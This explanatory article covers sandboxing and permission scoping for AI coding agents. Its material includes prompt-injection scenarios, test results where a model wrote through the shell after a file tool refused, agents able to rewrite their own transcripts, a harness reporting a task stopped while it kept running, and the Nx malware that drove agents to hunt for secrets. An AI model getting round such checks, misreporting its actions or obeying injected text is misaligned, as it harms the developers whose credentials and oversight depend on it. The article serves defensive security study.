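# Sandboxing and Capability Scoping for AI Agents: Inherited versus Explicit Access

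## What an agent inherits and what it is given

Sandboxing enforces a limit on the files, network connections and other programs that a piece of software can reach. Capability scoping gives software a short list of specific permissions for a particular job. Computer scientists have worked on both for about fifty years. Both are being discussed again because of AI agents, which are language models that people use to edit files, run programs and send data over a network.

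An agent that a developer starts on her own laptop can by default use almost anything she can, including documents, installed programs, saved logins and the office network. This access is called inherited, or implicit, because it comes with her user account. With explicit access, a person or a policy names each thing the agent may reach. The usual way to do this is with containers or virtual machines. A container is a group of processes that has its own view of files and the network but shares the host computer's kernel, the core of the operating system. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. With default settings, a container leaves more access inherited than many people assume.

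### From a tool call to a running process

A language model only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, a short structured passage that names a tool and gives the values to use with it, such as "run a shell command" and the command itself. A program called the harness finds the call in the text, carries it out and adds the result to what the model reads next. It then runs the model again and repeats the process until the task is done. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agentic computing as models completing a user's task by calling tools in a loop.

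The model usually runs in a provider's data centre and cannot open files on the user's laptop. The agent can reach them only through the harness and the processes that the harness starts. To understand what an agent can access, we therefore need to know where these processes get their rights.

On Linux, and similarly on macOS, every process has numeric user and group IDs, which the kernel checks when the process asks to open a file. The Linux manual page *credentials(7)* states that a child process inherits copies of its parent's user and group IDs. When a developer logs in, her terminal runs under her user ID. So do the harness she starts from the terminal, the shell the harness starts to carry out a tool call, and the version-control program `git` that the shell starts. No one decides at any step whether each program should have access to her files.

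An agent also inherits environment variables, which are named strings that programs read as settings and where developers often keep secrets. According to Linux man-pages' *environ(7)*, a child process gets a copy of its parent's environment. One variable, PATH, lists the folders where the shell looks for programs, so an agent with the developer's PATH can run her installed tools by name alone. It can also use the language packages on her disk.

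An agent running on a user's laptop can also use the logins of command-line tools for code hosts and cloud providers. After one login, such a tool usually saves a token, a secret string that stands in for a password, in a file or a credential store, and later commands use it without asking again. The agent can therefore act through the user's account by running the tool, without needing to see the token. The agent also shares the laptop's network access, so if the laptop is on a company's private network, the agent is too.

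*Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from NVIDIA's AI Red Team, starts from the fact that coding agents run command-line tools with the user's own permissions. It lists among an attacker's likely targets on a developer's machine the `~/.ssh` folder, which holds keys to other computers, and the `.env` files where projects keep their API tokens.

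Many harnesses ask the user to approve a command before running it, but approval does not change what the command can access once it is running. NVIDIA explains that a harness can inspect a tool call and its arguments beforehand but cannot monitor a subprocess after handing control to it. A developer who approves "run the tests" has therefore approved whatever the test scripts do under her account. NVIDIA also warns that people who must approve many commands get into the habit of approving them without reading them. It recommends setting limits in the operating system, beneath the harness, so that they cover every process however it starts.

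Some toolkits for building agents make inherited access the default. Strands Agents, for example, lets a programmer supply a sandbox in which commands will run. If the programmer doesn't supply one, the command and file tools run on the host with the full permissions of the agent process, as the documentation explains under the words "The default is not a sandbox".

### What a container starts with

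A container starts nearly empty, and its user adds to it. Docker is a widely used container system, and *Running containers*, its reference for the command that starts one, describes a container as a process on the host with its own file system, networking and process tree. The files come from an image, a stored file system of programs and packages that the user must specify in the command. A host folder, such as her home folder, appears inside only if she mounts it by naming the folder and where it should appear. On Linux, the container receives none of her environment variables except those she passes. It can't use hardware devices until she grants access to them, or receive incoming connections until she opens a port.

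That is explicit access as far as it goes. Several of Docker's defaults, however, let in things that nobody chose.

The developer names the image, and the agent inherits everything its builder put in it, including programs, packages, and possibly environment variables and a default user. An image reference includes a tag for the version, and Docker uses `latest` if she leaves the tag out, so the same command may start from different files in March and in June. She can prevent this by giving a digest, a fingerprint that identifies one exact image.

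Docker containers also have outgoing network access by default, through a built-in network that Docker's *Networking overview* calls the "default bridge". Blocking incoming traffic and allowing outgoing traffic is a sensible default for a web server, whose owner worries about intruders, but it doesn't stop an agent that handles secrets from leaking them.

The process in a Docker container runs as root, the Linux administrator account, unless the image or the command sets another user. Docker withholds 27 of the 41 special kernel privileges in its tables, including those for loading kernel modules and setting the system clock. The 14 it leaves include the power to bypass permission checks on files. (Linux calls these privileges "capabilities", a word with an older and quite different meaning in security.) Mounts are read-write by default, so whatever the agent does to a mounted folder happens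 to the real folder on the host. Docker also sets no memory limit by default, so a runaway process can use up memory that the rest of the machine needs.

If a developer gives Docker an environment variable's name without a value, Docker copies in the variable's current value from the host. She chose the name deliberately, but the value may be a token that grants far more access than the job needs. The `--privileged` option grants much broader access, giving a container nearly the same access to the host as a process running outside any container.

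Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, gives the example of an agent that works inside a container holding credentials for Amazon's cloud and can use them while reading code from strangers. Goel also ran a small test with a simple agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. In a scenario with secrets in environment variables and no defences, the agent behaved unsafely in all ten runs. Ten runs with one model in a purpose-built scenario cannot show how often this happens in ordinary use, but the test illustrates that a command and an environment containing secrets can be enough, without any software flaw.

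### The same task on a laptop and in a container

Suppose the developer asks her agent to "fix a failing test and push a branch". A test is a small program that checks whether another program behaves correctly. A branch is a separate line of changes to a project, and pushing it means uploading it to a code host such as GitHub. The agent only needs to read and edit one project, run its tests, perhaps download a missing package, and upload one branch.

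In the first arrangement, she starts the harness from her terminal and everything runs under her account. In the second, the harness stays on the laptop but sends its commands into a container, which Strands Agents supports. She mounts the project folder and sets the container to run as an ordinary user instead of root. She passes in one token, which the code host accepts only for pushes to the branch `fix-test`. If a host cannot issue a token that narrow, a rule on its server has to protect the other branches. She allows network access to only two domains, the code host's and the package registry's. She also needs a way to enforce the domain list, and NVIDIA suggests a web proxy or filtering by address and port.

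| | On the laptop | In the container |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Everything her account can open, including other projects and SSH keys | The project folder, plus the files in the image |
| Environment variables | A full copy of her terminal's set | Those from the image and from Docker, plus the token |
| Programs and packages | Everything she has installed | What the image holds, plus downloads from the registry |
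| Logins | Her code-host account, her cloud account, any other tool she has logged in to | One token for one branch |
| Network | Any address the laptop can reach, private company services included | Two domains |

Either agent can do the job. The branch that reaches the code host may be identical in both cases, and a reviewer cannot tell from the code which arrangement produced it.

The next day she begins some unrelated work and saves a new cloud key in a file in her home folder. She changes nothing about either agent. The laptop agent can read the key at once, because the file belongs to the account under which that agent runs. The container agent cannot, since she never mounted her home folder, and even with the key in hand it could not contact the cloud provider, whose domain is not on the list. (Had she put the key in an environment variable in her terminal, a harness that was already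 running would not have it, because a process copies its parent's variables at the start. It would have the key the next time she launched it from there.)

So the laptop agent gains access to more as she uses the machine, even for work unrelated to the agent, while the container agent's access stays limited to what she listed. But a mount exposes everything in its folder, including files added later, so if she had saved the key in a `.env` file inside the project, the container agent would have had access to it too.

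### Ambient authority, capabilities and least privilege

The laptop agent has what security researchers call ambient authority. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) define this as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". They compare it to a world with doors but no keys, where each door opens by itself for the right person. Their technical example is the Unix function `open()`. A program calls it with a file name but no credential, and the request succeeds or fails depending on the account the program runs under.

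Miller and colleagues also explain why permissions based on user accounts are coarse. A system that stores a list of permitted users with each file needs those users to be defined in advance, so it grants access to accounts, which change slowly, rather than to running programs, which start and stop constantly. They knew of no system of this type that gave each process its own rights. Phones and some desktop systems have since separated permissions more finely between applications, but a program started from a terminal still usually runs with the permissions of the person who started it.

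They favour capabilities instead. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its presenter may access the object named in it. A file name only identifies a resource, but Miller and colleagues stress that a capability both identifies the resource and carries the right to use it.

The container agent meets this standard only in part. Its token is specific, but any process in the container can read, copy and use it. Every command the agent runs there can also use the mount and reach the two domains without specifying which access it is using. Authority inside the container is therefore still ambient, though there is much less of it. Some designs go further and keep the token outside the container, where a credential proxy adds it to permitted requests.

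Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They argue that this limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit when a question of misuse comes up. Under their related principle of fail-safe defaults, a system starts with no access and adds permissions, instead of starting with full access and adding prohibitions. Their reason is that a missing permission is easier to notice than a missing prohibition. If the developer forgets to allow the package registry, an installation fails and she finds out within a minute. If she relies on prohibitions and forgets to block a folder, she may never find out because everything still works.

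Explicit access requires somebody to know the smallest set of permissions a task needs. The developer of an ordinary phone app can declare its permissions once, and a reviewer can compare them with the code. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent has no fixed code to compare with, only a plain-language request that can change halfway through. They give the example of an agent told to comment on issue 745 in a GitLab project. Within GitLab, it should have access only to that issue and its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the right permissions change. The container in the worked example has the same weakness, since next week's bug will need another branch and another token. The need to write a new list for each task is the main practical objection to explicit access, and it is a fair one. People who tire of doing this will write one broad list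 and leave it in place.

### The confused deputy and prompt injection

Too much authority is dangerous even in a program that works as its author intended. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the standard example, a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, SYSX, so the staff gave it permission to write to any file in that directory. Users could also choose where the compiler wrote its debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. The operating system let the compiler open the file because it had permission to write there, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

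The user had no right to write to the billing file, but the compiler did, and it used that right on the user's behalf with no way to distinguish its two sources of authority. Hardy finds the obvious repairs inadequate. The compiler cannot refuse all output to SYSX, because some users may have good reason to write there, and refusing only the billing file would leave other sensitive files in SYSX exposed. The staff added a way for a program to declare which of its two authorities it was using, but soon met programs that needed more than two. Hardy's solution is capabilities. The compiler would hold one for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the output file. A user without a capability for the billing file could not pass one to the compiler.

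*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026) calls language-model agents confused deputies "by construction", because they act on natural-language instructions that may come from an adversary. Its example is an email agent whose user wants a summary of one message. If the agent can also send, forward and delete mail, only the model's willingness to refuse prevents a hostile message from triggering those actions.

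The parallel with Hardy's compiler is good but not exact. The compiler wrote where the user told it to write, and the system applied the wrong permission. An agent, unlike the compiler, chooses which capability to use, and hostile text can lead it to use a valid one for a bad purpose. Keeping authorities separate was enough for the compiler, but an agent must also lack the dangerous authority while it reads untrusted text. Iyer and Suresh Babu propose doing this with a filter that hides high-risk tools until a trusted step has authorised them. They acknowledge that the filter does not prevent misuse after authorisation.

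Prompt injection is hostile text in material an agent reads that the agent follows as if it were an instruction. For coding agents, the sources NVIDIA lists are malicious repositories, pull requests (proposed changes to a project), version histories, the files that configure an agent, and replies from MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, connect prompt injection to the much older problem that computers store code and data in the same memory, which has always let attackers pass off one as the other. The distinction is even less clear in an agent because ordinary text steers the program.

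A designer cannot simply switch this behaviour off. Christodorescu and colleagues note that agents have to take direction from what they read; documentation for a tool is useful only if it changes how the agent uses the tool. An agent that finds that issue 745 depends on a second issue, and summarises both, has served its user well. In their account, this differs from an attack in where the text came from and how far it shifts the task, and current agents are poorly equipped to judge where text came from.

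In the worked example, suppose a file in one of the project's packages contains an injection telling the agent to collect the keys in `~/.ssh` and post them to a web address. If the agent obeys, the attacker gets the keys from the laptop, but in the container the agent finds no such folder and cannot reach the address. The injection could still supply the attacker's token and ask the container agent to push the whole project to the attacker's repository on the same code host. The domain list allows this because it restricts which sites the agent can reach, not which accounts it can use there. The injection could also have the agent add malicious code to the project's test scripts, which will run with the developer's full access when she next runs them on her laptop.

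### Three test questions

People want three different things from explicit access, and an arrangement can supply one of them without the others.

Security here means preventing the violations that Saltzer and Schroeder list: unauthorised release of information, unauthorised changes to it, and denial of its use to authorised users. The test is to ask what the agent could read, change, send out or shut down if it followed a hostile instruction. A model that resists injection better makes a bad outcome less likely, but does not reduce the range of harm the agent could do if it obeyed.

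Reproducibility means that another person, working only from a written description, could start an agent on another machine with the same programs, files and access. The output may still differ, since a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. The laptop setup is not reproducible because nobody has written down years of installations and logins. The container's reproducibility depends on details. Fixing the image by its digest helps a good deal, but a `latest` tag, a variable whose value comes from the host, or a test script that downloads the newest version of a package each makes the setup less reproducible.

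Auditability is whether someone who was not present can later establish what the agent could reach and what it did. Saltzer and Schroeder call the entity that receives permissions a principal, and treat it as the unit of accountability. On the laptop, the developer and her agent are a single principal. A strange push appears under her name in the code host's log whichever of them made it, whereas a separate token for the agent at least lets an investigator tell the two apart. Saltzer and Schroeder also considered whether reliable records of a break-in could replace prevention, and reported that designers rarely relied on them because a clever attacker can undo both the damage and the records. An agent running under the developer's account can edit her command history like any other file she owns, so a useful log has to be stored somewhere that account cannot write.

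## Three coding agents running with the developer's own access

Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI are coding agents that developers start from a terminal. Their processes run under the developer's account, so unless someone confines them, they are in the same position as the laptop agent in the worked example. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that these products put very little between the text a model produces and that account.

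The title refers to a processor's privilege levels, or rings. The kernel runs in ring 0 and controls the whole machine, while ordinary programs run in ring 3 and get what they need through the kernel. Li and colleagues argue that an agent has no internal equivalent of ring 3. The user's request, a web page and a downloaded add-on all reach the same model, and whatever the model outputs runs with the user's full authority. Taken literally, the title is wrong, since the agents are ordinary programs and cannot read another user's private files or load a kernel module. But on a single-user laptop, that user's account can reach nearly everything worth stealing, so the exaggeration matters little.

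### A checklist from operating-system textbooks

An operating system shares a computer's resources among programs, makes them go through an interface it controls, and keeps state from one session to the next. Li and colleagues point out that a coding agent now does the same for its tasks, helpers and extensions, so they ask which of an operating system's protections the agent also has.

They took their checklist from standard textbooks, not from research on agents. It lists 116 mechanisms in 19 subsystems, such as processes, files, networking and identity. They searched product documentation, source code and research from 2022 to 2026 for a counterpart to each mechanism, and gave each mechanism one of five verdicts.

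| Verdict | Meaning | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic | Works essentially as it does in an operating system | Reading a file | 11 |
| Degraded | The function exists, but its protection depends on the model's obedience or on a check that another route avoids | A path check in one tool | 26 |
| Missing | The authors found no counterpart | A memory limit for each task | 65 |
| Mutated | Exists but behaves differently, so the usual reasoning about it fails | An audit log that the audited program writes | 14 |
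| Novel | Has no equivalent in an operating system | Tokens, which cost both computing time and money | 9 |

The counts add up to more than 116 because each novel mechanism also received one of the other verdicts. Of the 11 mechanisms that carried over intact, seven provide functions and only four provide protection, all at the boundary between the agent and the host.

A checklist like this can reveal gaps that a list of known attacks would miss. For example, earlier classifications of attacks on agents had no category for time, but every operating system has a clock, which raises the question of where an agent gets the date. Agents get it from text, and when a tool returned a false time, they accepted it in all 15 runs. But a false date in a note changed nothing in 30 runs because the agents checked the system clock.

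Li and colleagues separate isomorphic from degraded using the criteria for a reference monitor that James Anderson set out in a 1972 study for the US Air Force. A reference monitor checks a program's access to resources. It must check every access, the program must not be able to alter it, and it must be small and simple enough for someone to show that it is correct.

An instruction to the model such as "stay in this directory" fails all three criteria. The model may not follow it, hostile text in the same input can override it, and nobody can inspect a neural network well enough to prove what the instruction will do. A hook is a program that the harness runs before a tool call and that can block the call. The authors judge that a hook meets the first two criteria and that a sandbox on the host meets all three. The sandbox's grade on the third criterion is generous, because they asked only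 whether someone can check its policy in advance. A container also depends on the whole Linux kernel, which is far too large to verify in Anderson's sense.

### Thirteen experiments on the finished products

Documentation often describes a limit without saying whether it is enforced in code or only written into a prompt. The authors ran thirteen experiments, covering 25 of the 116 mechanisms, mostly where they could not settle this by reading. They ran each product in a fresh container without internet access and judged the result by the container's state afterwards, not by what the tools reported. One tool had printed "deleted" for a command that the product had refused. They tested three permission modes, which they call default, edits and bypass.

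In some runs, a script issued the product's own tool calls in place of the model, which shows whether the harness blocks an action regardless of what a model might choose. In others, a real model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, chose what to do. These model runs were normally repeated five times. Five successes in five tries are statistically compatible with a true rate as low as 57 per cent, so the paper claims only that no exception was seen.

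The experiments matched the earlier analysis for 16 of the 25 mechanisms and gave a more precise description for 7. Two verdicts changed from missing to degraded. The documentation had suggested that agents had no stable identifiers for background tasks and no way to identify the sender of a message, but the products had weak versions of both.

| Test | Claude Code | Codex CLI | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
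| File tool writes outside the project, bypass mode | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
| Shell writes outside the project, bypass mode | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Built-in web tool checks for internal addresses | Yes | Has no such tool | Yes |
| Real model reached an internal address | 0 of 5 runs; never tried | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Real model, when asked, printed a secret from another process | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5; masked it |
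| Sub-agent can write outside the project | When its parent can | When its parent can | When its parent can |
| Stopping a background task | Reports success, but the process survives | Works | Has no stop tool |
| Agent can rewrite its own transcript, bypass mode | Yes | Yes | A command filter stopped it |

### Credentials pass to every process

Li and colleagues conclude that agents have no credential isolation. Every command, MCP server and sub-agent (an agent that another agent starts to do part of a job) inherits the credentials in the harness's environment and configuration files. So an MCP server that only formats dates can get the same cloud key as one that manages the cloud account. This applies to servers that the harness starts on the same machine, since a remote server receives only what the harness sends it.

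The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than for some of the others. The relevant experiment showed that, under all three products, one process could read the environment variables of another process belonging to the same user. It did not include starting an MCP server and checking what the server had inherited. That part of the conclusion is a reasonable inference from how the products and the operating system work.

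The result they did test makes the problem harder to fix, because removing secrets from the environment before starting a child process achieves little if the child can read the parent's environment. The harness would also have to run the child under another account, or somewhere it cannot see the parent.

When the researchers asked the real model to read such a secret, it usually printed the value under Claude Code and Codex CLI but masked it under Gemini CLI. They attribute the difference to the model and not to the harness, but the same model ran in all three products, so the model alone can't explain it. Each product's instructions or tools presumably also changed how the model behaved, as the researchers suggest when they discuss the network experiment. No harness blocked the read.

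### A check in one tool leaves the others open

Gemini CLI's file tool refused to write outside the project folder even in bypass mode, including when the script tried an indirect path. But only the file tool had this check, and a shell command could write to the same place. In all five runs with a real model, the model wrote the file through the shell, and in four of them it did so after the file tool had refused. The model did this to finish its task, with no attacker involved.

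Network access had the same weakness. The built-in web tools in Claude Code and Gemini CLI check whether an address is internal, but a scripted shell command reached an internal host under all three products. With the real model, Codex CLI's agent reached the host every time, probably in part because it has no web tool and used the shell instead. Claude Code's agent never tried to reach the host in five runs, but that was the model's choice, and it could still try in another run.

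With a per-process check, the operating system applies the limit to a process and everything that process starts, whichever tool the model picks. Codex CLI does this with a kernel sandbox in its default and edits modes. In those modes, Claude Code asks the developer for approval, though it also offers an operating-system sandbox. In the researchers' tests, Codex CLI's sandbox and Claude Code's approval prompt both held. Neither applies in bypass mode, where a shell command reached the forbidden path in every product.

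Li and colleagues generalise too far from this. They conclude that the three products enforce boundaries per tool and not per process, and they write in an appendix that none of the path checks applies once an agent uses a shell command. The conclusion fits Gemini CLI's path check and the two web tools well, but their own results do not support it for Codex CLI. Codex CLI has a per-process boundary that bypass mode removes, and they report its shell as unchecked only in that mode.

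Claude Code and Codex CLI can also use a second model to approve or block actions. The researchers tested five kinds of failed reply from this monitor, such as an empty reply or a dropped connection, and both products blocked the action each time. With GPT-6.1 Sol as the monitor, Codex CLI approved 30 of 30 harmless actions and Claude Code approved 14 of 15. Each monitored action used between 30,000 and 180,000 input tokens in Claude Code, compared with about 6,000 in Codex CLI.

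Both monitors read text that the agent controls, so an injection that misleads the agent might mislead the monitor too. The researchers did not test this by looking for text that would persuade a monitor to approve something harmful.

### Sub-agents get what their parent has

Sub-agents could in principle reduce the confused deputy risk. A parent agent could assign the reading of untrusted web pages to a sub-agent that can't write files or use credentials, and take back only a summary. No such restriction appeared by default in the experiments. In all 45 runs, across three products and three permission modes, a sub-agent could write outside the project exactly when its parent could.

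According to Li and colleagues' summary, Claude Code's documentation describes sub-agents as having independent permissions. A developer can therefore apparently narrow a sub-agent's access, but she has to remember to do so, which is the usual problem with inherited access. The experiment shows what happens when she doesn't narrow it.

The parent agent must also be able to identify who wrote the summary it receives. The researchers had a sub-agent put a false sender name in its report. Claude Code rewrote the false label and Gemini CLI wrapped the report so that the label could not pass as real, but in Codex CLI the false label looked the same as a genuine one. The researchers did not test whether this changed the parent model's behavior.

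Inherited access can also outlast the task. Claude Code reported that it had stopped a background task and removed it from its list, but the process kept running. A developer reading that message has no reason to think anything is still using her account.

### The transcript as evidence

Each of the three products saves a transcript of the session, including the user's requests, the tool calls and their results, and an investigator would naturally start there. But the transcript is an ordinary file under the same account as the agent. In bypass mode, the agents in Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite it. Gemini CLI stopped the attempt, but only because a filter rejected the form of the command. The file itself was unprotected.

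The products also treat the transcript as genuine when they resume a session. In all 24 runs, a forged record in the right format reached the model as if the user had written it. A false entry can therefore mislead the agent in its next session as well as the investigator. The researchers informed the vendors but do not consider this an exploit, since it requires write access to the user's files. That reasoning is fair for an outside attacker, but an agent following an injection already has that access.

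A common remedy is a hash chain, in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before it, so that changing an old entry breaks the chain. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, explain why this isn't enough when the audited party writes the log. Suppose an agent sends two emails with permission and records both. Now suppose it also sends a third without permission and doesn't record it. The log is identical in both cases, and all its fingerprints and signatures are valid. An auditor who has only the log can't tell the two cases apart, so the verdict on whether all the emails had permission should be "undecidable".

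Zhao and colleagues also cite an experiment by Dai and colleagues, who introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the records of an agent harness. The harness's own hash-chained log revealed none of them, while a log kept outside the harness revealed all 28. This is a single preprint with few cases, but the result is unsurprising.

The reliability of the outside record depends on who writes it as well as where it is stored. Copying the transcript to a server that the agent cannot reach protects it from later changes, but the harness still supplies the contents. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) therefore claims to protect only records captured before the tampering. It reports that investigators of the 2026 Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents broke into a company that hosts AI models, found attempts to spoof or alter transcripts. *NovaFabric* (2026) calls for records that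 reveal tampering, allow a run to be replayed, let secrets be redacted and work with any vendor's model, but a record could meet all these requirements and still lack an action that was never captured.

Zhao and colleagues recommend comparing the agent's log with a second log written by something the agent does not control, such as a gateway that every relevant action must pass through. The agent may have invented an entry that appears only in its own log, and may have omitted one that appears only in the gateway's.

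Suppose the developer in the worked example says her agent pushed only to the branch `fix-test` in March. The code host keeps its own log of pushes. A single push by the agent to another branch would disprove her claim, even if other records are missing. Confirming the claim requires a complete log for March and proof that every push by the agent went to `fix-test`, which nobody can establish if she and the agent share a login.

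A code host's log covers only pushes, and a network proxy's covers only connections. If the agent opened the developer's SSH keys and did nothing further, neither log would show it. An investigator would need a protected record from the operating system beneath the agent, which few people keep on a laptop.

### How well the central claim holds up

The central claim is that agents acquired an operating system's functions without its protections. The figure of 65 missing mechanisms is the weakest support for it, because a missing debugger counts as much as missing least privilege and some gaps are counted more than once. Control groups, the Linux feature that limits the memory and processor time a group of processes can use, are listed as missing under both isolation and resource accounting. The entries for crash reports and error codes also refer back to gaps in other subsystems.

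The verdicts on 84 of the 116 mechanisms are also untested and rest on the paper's own analysis of documentation and design. By the paper's calculation, at least half of the mechanisms would still be missing if these verdicts changed at the same rate as the tested ones. But the 25 tested mechanisms were not chosen at random, as the paper acknowledges, so the rate may not carry over. Eight further corrections would bring the missing share below half. The broad pattern would probably still hold in that case, but the percentage is only an estimate.

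*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) provides independent support for this pattern. In all four general-purpose assistants studied (OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw), the code that controls file access runs at the same privilege level as the code that processes untrusted input. The researchers excluded coding agents because they considered their environments and privilege boundaries more tightly controlled. That may well be true of coding agents that a vendor hosts, but it looks doubtful for the ones developers run on their own machines, given what Li and colleagues found.

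The map lists host sandboxes and virtual machines among the mechanisms that carried over intact. According to the study, however, enclosing the whole agent in one of them changes no verdict about protection inside the agent. Inside the container, the shell can still write where the file tool refused, and sub-agents still share their parent's permissions, but these failures then expose only what is in the container. The study gives host sandboxes full marks as reference monitors, so the 65 gaps don't prove that sandboxes don't help.

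What goes inside the sandbox also matters. In the worked example, the harness stays on the laptop and only the agent's commands run in the container. If the transcript also stays on the laptop and no mount exposes it, those commands cannot rewrite it. The harness could still leave something out of the transcript, but one of the study's more serious problems would be much smaller. The claim that an outer sandbox changes nothing inside the agent applies to a sandbox that holds both the agent and its records.

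The experiments test whether a boundary exists. They don't measure how often a missing boundary leads to harm, and Li and colleagues report no attack success rates. Sometimes the model's behavior made up for a missing check. For example, most of the products' file tools will overwrite a change someone else has just made to the same file, but the change survived in all 99 valid runs with a real model because the model reread the file or added its text at the end. These runs used only one model, with no person present and nobody trying to make it misbehave.

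## The compromised Nx packages of August 2025

Li and colleagues ran their experiments with no attacker present. In August 2025, an attacker had already tried to use coding agents against the developers who had installed them. The attacker got in through Nx, a tool that builds and tests JavaScript and TypeScript projects. Nx is installed about 6 million times a week, according to Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, the maintainers' account of the attack.

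Developers get Nx from npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. An npm package can include a script that runs automatically during installation, under the account of the person installing it. The package therefore inherits that person's access, just as an agent does, and installing it lets its publisher run code with all the developer's rights. Packages can also install other packages they depend on, so the developer may never have heard of the publisher.

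### How the attacker got the publishing token

On 21 August the Nx team added a workflow, a set of commands that GitHub runs automatically, to check the titles of pull requests. The workflow pasted each title into a shell command, so anyone could make GitHub run a command by putting it in a title. The team removed the workflow from the main branch the next day, after a warning on X, but older branches still contained it. The maintainers believe the attacker opened a pull request against one of those branches on 24 August. OSV's *Malicious code in nx (npm)* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, reproduces the maintainers' advisory and full timeline.

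The team had thought the title checker fairly harmless because it had no access to secrets. But it ran with a token that could write to the repository, and the attacker used that token to start a second workflow, which held the npm publishing token, and steal the publishing token. Strumpflohner traces the write permission to an old GitHub default. In February 2023, GitHub made workflow tokens read-only by default in new repositories but left existing ones unchanged. Probably nobody at Nx decided to give the title checker write access.

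The attacker published the first malicious packages at 6:32 p.m. US Eastern time on 26 August. By 8:37 p.m. the attacker had published eight malicious versions of the main `nx` package (20.9.0 to 20.12.0 and 21.5.0 to 21.8.0), and the attacker also published malicious versions of seven supporting packages. A user reported the problem at 8:30, a team member noticed at 9:58, and npm removed most of the packages at 10:44.

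That makes a little over four hours online. Kurmi (2025), of the security company StepSecurity, counted just over five hours. Two of the supporting packages, `@nx/key` and `@nx/enterprise-cloud`, stayed up for nearly twelve hours, until npm removed them at 6:20 the next morning.

### From the install script to the saved login

If the developer in the worked example had installed Nx that evening, the install script would have run under her account and could have read her environment variables, npm and GitHub tokens, and SSH keys.

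The script then looked for three command-line agents: Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q. It started any it found in a mode that skips approval requests and told the agent to list files that might hold secrets. The agent ran as a subprocess of the script, so it also had the developer's rights and her login with the AI provider. The script then collected files from that list.

The script used GitHub's command-line tool, and the login saved in it, to create a public repository in the developer's own account and upload the data there. GitHub's log would have shown the developer creating the repository, which is why the maintainers told users to search their own logs for one they didn't recognise.

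The script ran into the limits of her account only once. It added a shutdown command to the shell startup files, but the command required administrator rights. The next terminal she opened would therefore have asked for her password, and the command would have worked only if she typed it.

Some victims installed the compromised package without knowing it. Nx Console, an extension for the VS Code editor, installed the latest `nx` package to check its version, so opening the editor was enough, even for people with no Nx project. The maintainers' advisory in OSV lists AI agents among the other less obvious ways packages get installed. An agent fixing a failing test may well install a package, and if that package is compromised, its script then tries to use the agent.

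This case does not quite fit either of the standard descriptions of agent attacks. The agent was not a confused deputy in Hardy's sense, because the script already had all the access to the developer's files that the agent had. The attack was not prompt injection either, because the instruction arrived as the user's request rather than in a document the agent was reading. The script and the developer shared one account, so the operating system's permissions did not distinguish the script's request from the developer's.

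### How much leaked

Three security companies published counts. Semgrep's *Security Alert* (2025) gave an early victim count on 27 August. GitGuardian (2025) based its count on its own monitoring of GitHub, which includes deleted repositories. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* was written after the main activity had subsided and drew on data from over a thousand victims.

| What was counted | Semgrep | GitGuardian | Wiz |
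|---|---|---|---|
| People or repositories affected | At least 1,400 people | 1,346 repositories, of which 1,079 held a secret | Over 1,700 users |
| Distinct secrets leaked | Not given | 2,349, about half still valid | Over 2,000, verified |
| Private repositories later made public | Not given | 10,767 | Over 6,700, from at least 480 accounts |

The first row mixes counts of people and repositories, and one person could have several repositories if the script ran more than once. None of the figures covers people whose machines had no working GitHub login. The script collected their secrets and left them on the disk, and Wiz could not say how many people this affected.

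The last row covers a second attack, which began on 28 August. GitHub had removed the public repositories by then, but this did not revoke the tokens leaked in them. Wiz found that almost 90 per cent of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than 24 hours after the removal. Attackers used them to make private repositories public, and many of these contained further secrets.

Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* describes a company where the attack spread from GitHub to its Amazon cloud. An employee opened an editor with Nx Console, and the script took the employee's GitHub token. A group that Google tracks as UNC6426 used the token to find the credentials of a GitHub service account. That account could obtain temporary access to the company's Amazon cloud through a role with permission to create other roles. The group created an administrator role, copied files and shut down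 production servers. It gained full administrator rights less than 72 hours after the token was stolen.

### What the agents added

The agents contributed little to these losses. Wiz separates what the script took directly, including the environment variables and the GitHub and npm tokens, from what it took with an agent's help. Agents helped find more than 20,000 files, but these contained fewer than 100 distinct valid secrets. That is less than 5 per cent of the more than 2,000 secrets overall, if the two counts are comparable.

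About half the victims in Wiz's sample had at least one of the three agents, while GitGuardian found a language-model client on 33 per cent of compromised systems. The malware often could not use an installed agent. Some agents had no credit or no valid login, and in some cases nobody had given the approval that Claude Code required before running in its mode for skipping approvals.

Agents that did start often refused. Wiz reports that Claude rejected almost a quarter of the requests. Amazon Q, which uses Claude models, behaved similarly, and Gemini refused less often. The attacker reworded the instruction during the evening, which affected whether the agents refused. Almost a quarter of the Gemini attempts failed because Gemini CLI by default confined the search to its working folder. In many other cases the agent searched only Nx's own folder and returned the same 14 or 15 harmless files.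 Overall, Wiz estimates that theft through an agent succeeded in under a quarter of cases.

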